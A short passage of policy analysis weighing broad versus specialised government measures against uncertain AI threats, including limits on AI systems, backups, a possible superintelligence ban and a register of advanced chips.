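A government that knew the main threat could adopt the measure designed for it. Suppose instead that it considers superior intelligence, dangerous capabilities, weak defences and dependence equally likely to be the main threat, and that the total risk would be the same in each case. A specialised measure that removes 60% of the risk if it targets the main threat, and none otherwise, removes 15% on average. A broad measure that removes 20% in every case does better. The specialised measure becomes better once the government is more than one-third confident that the measure targets the main threat.

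This favours starting with measures that work against several pathways, such as strict limits on what AI systems may do, reliable backups and staff who can take over. They cost little compared with a ban and do not depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. But if superintelligence is close and its dangers are as great as MIRI believes, these measures will not be enough. People who are fairly confident of both have good reason to put a ban first.

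Timing also matters because some measures will become harder to adopt. A government that has not decided whether to ban superintelligence could still start a register of advanced chips, since it might not be able to enforce a later ban without knowing where the chips are.
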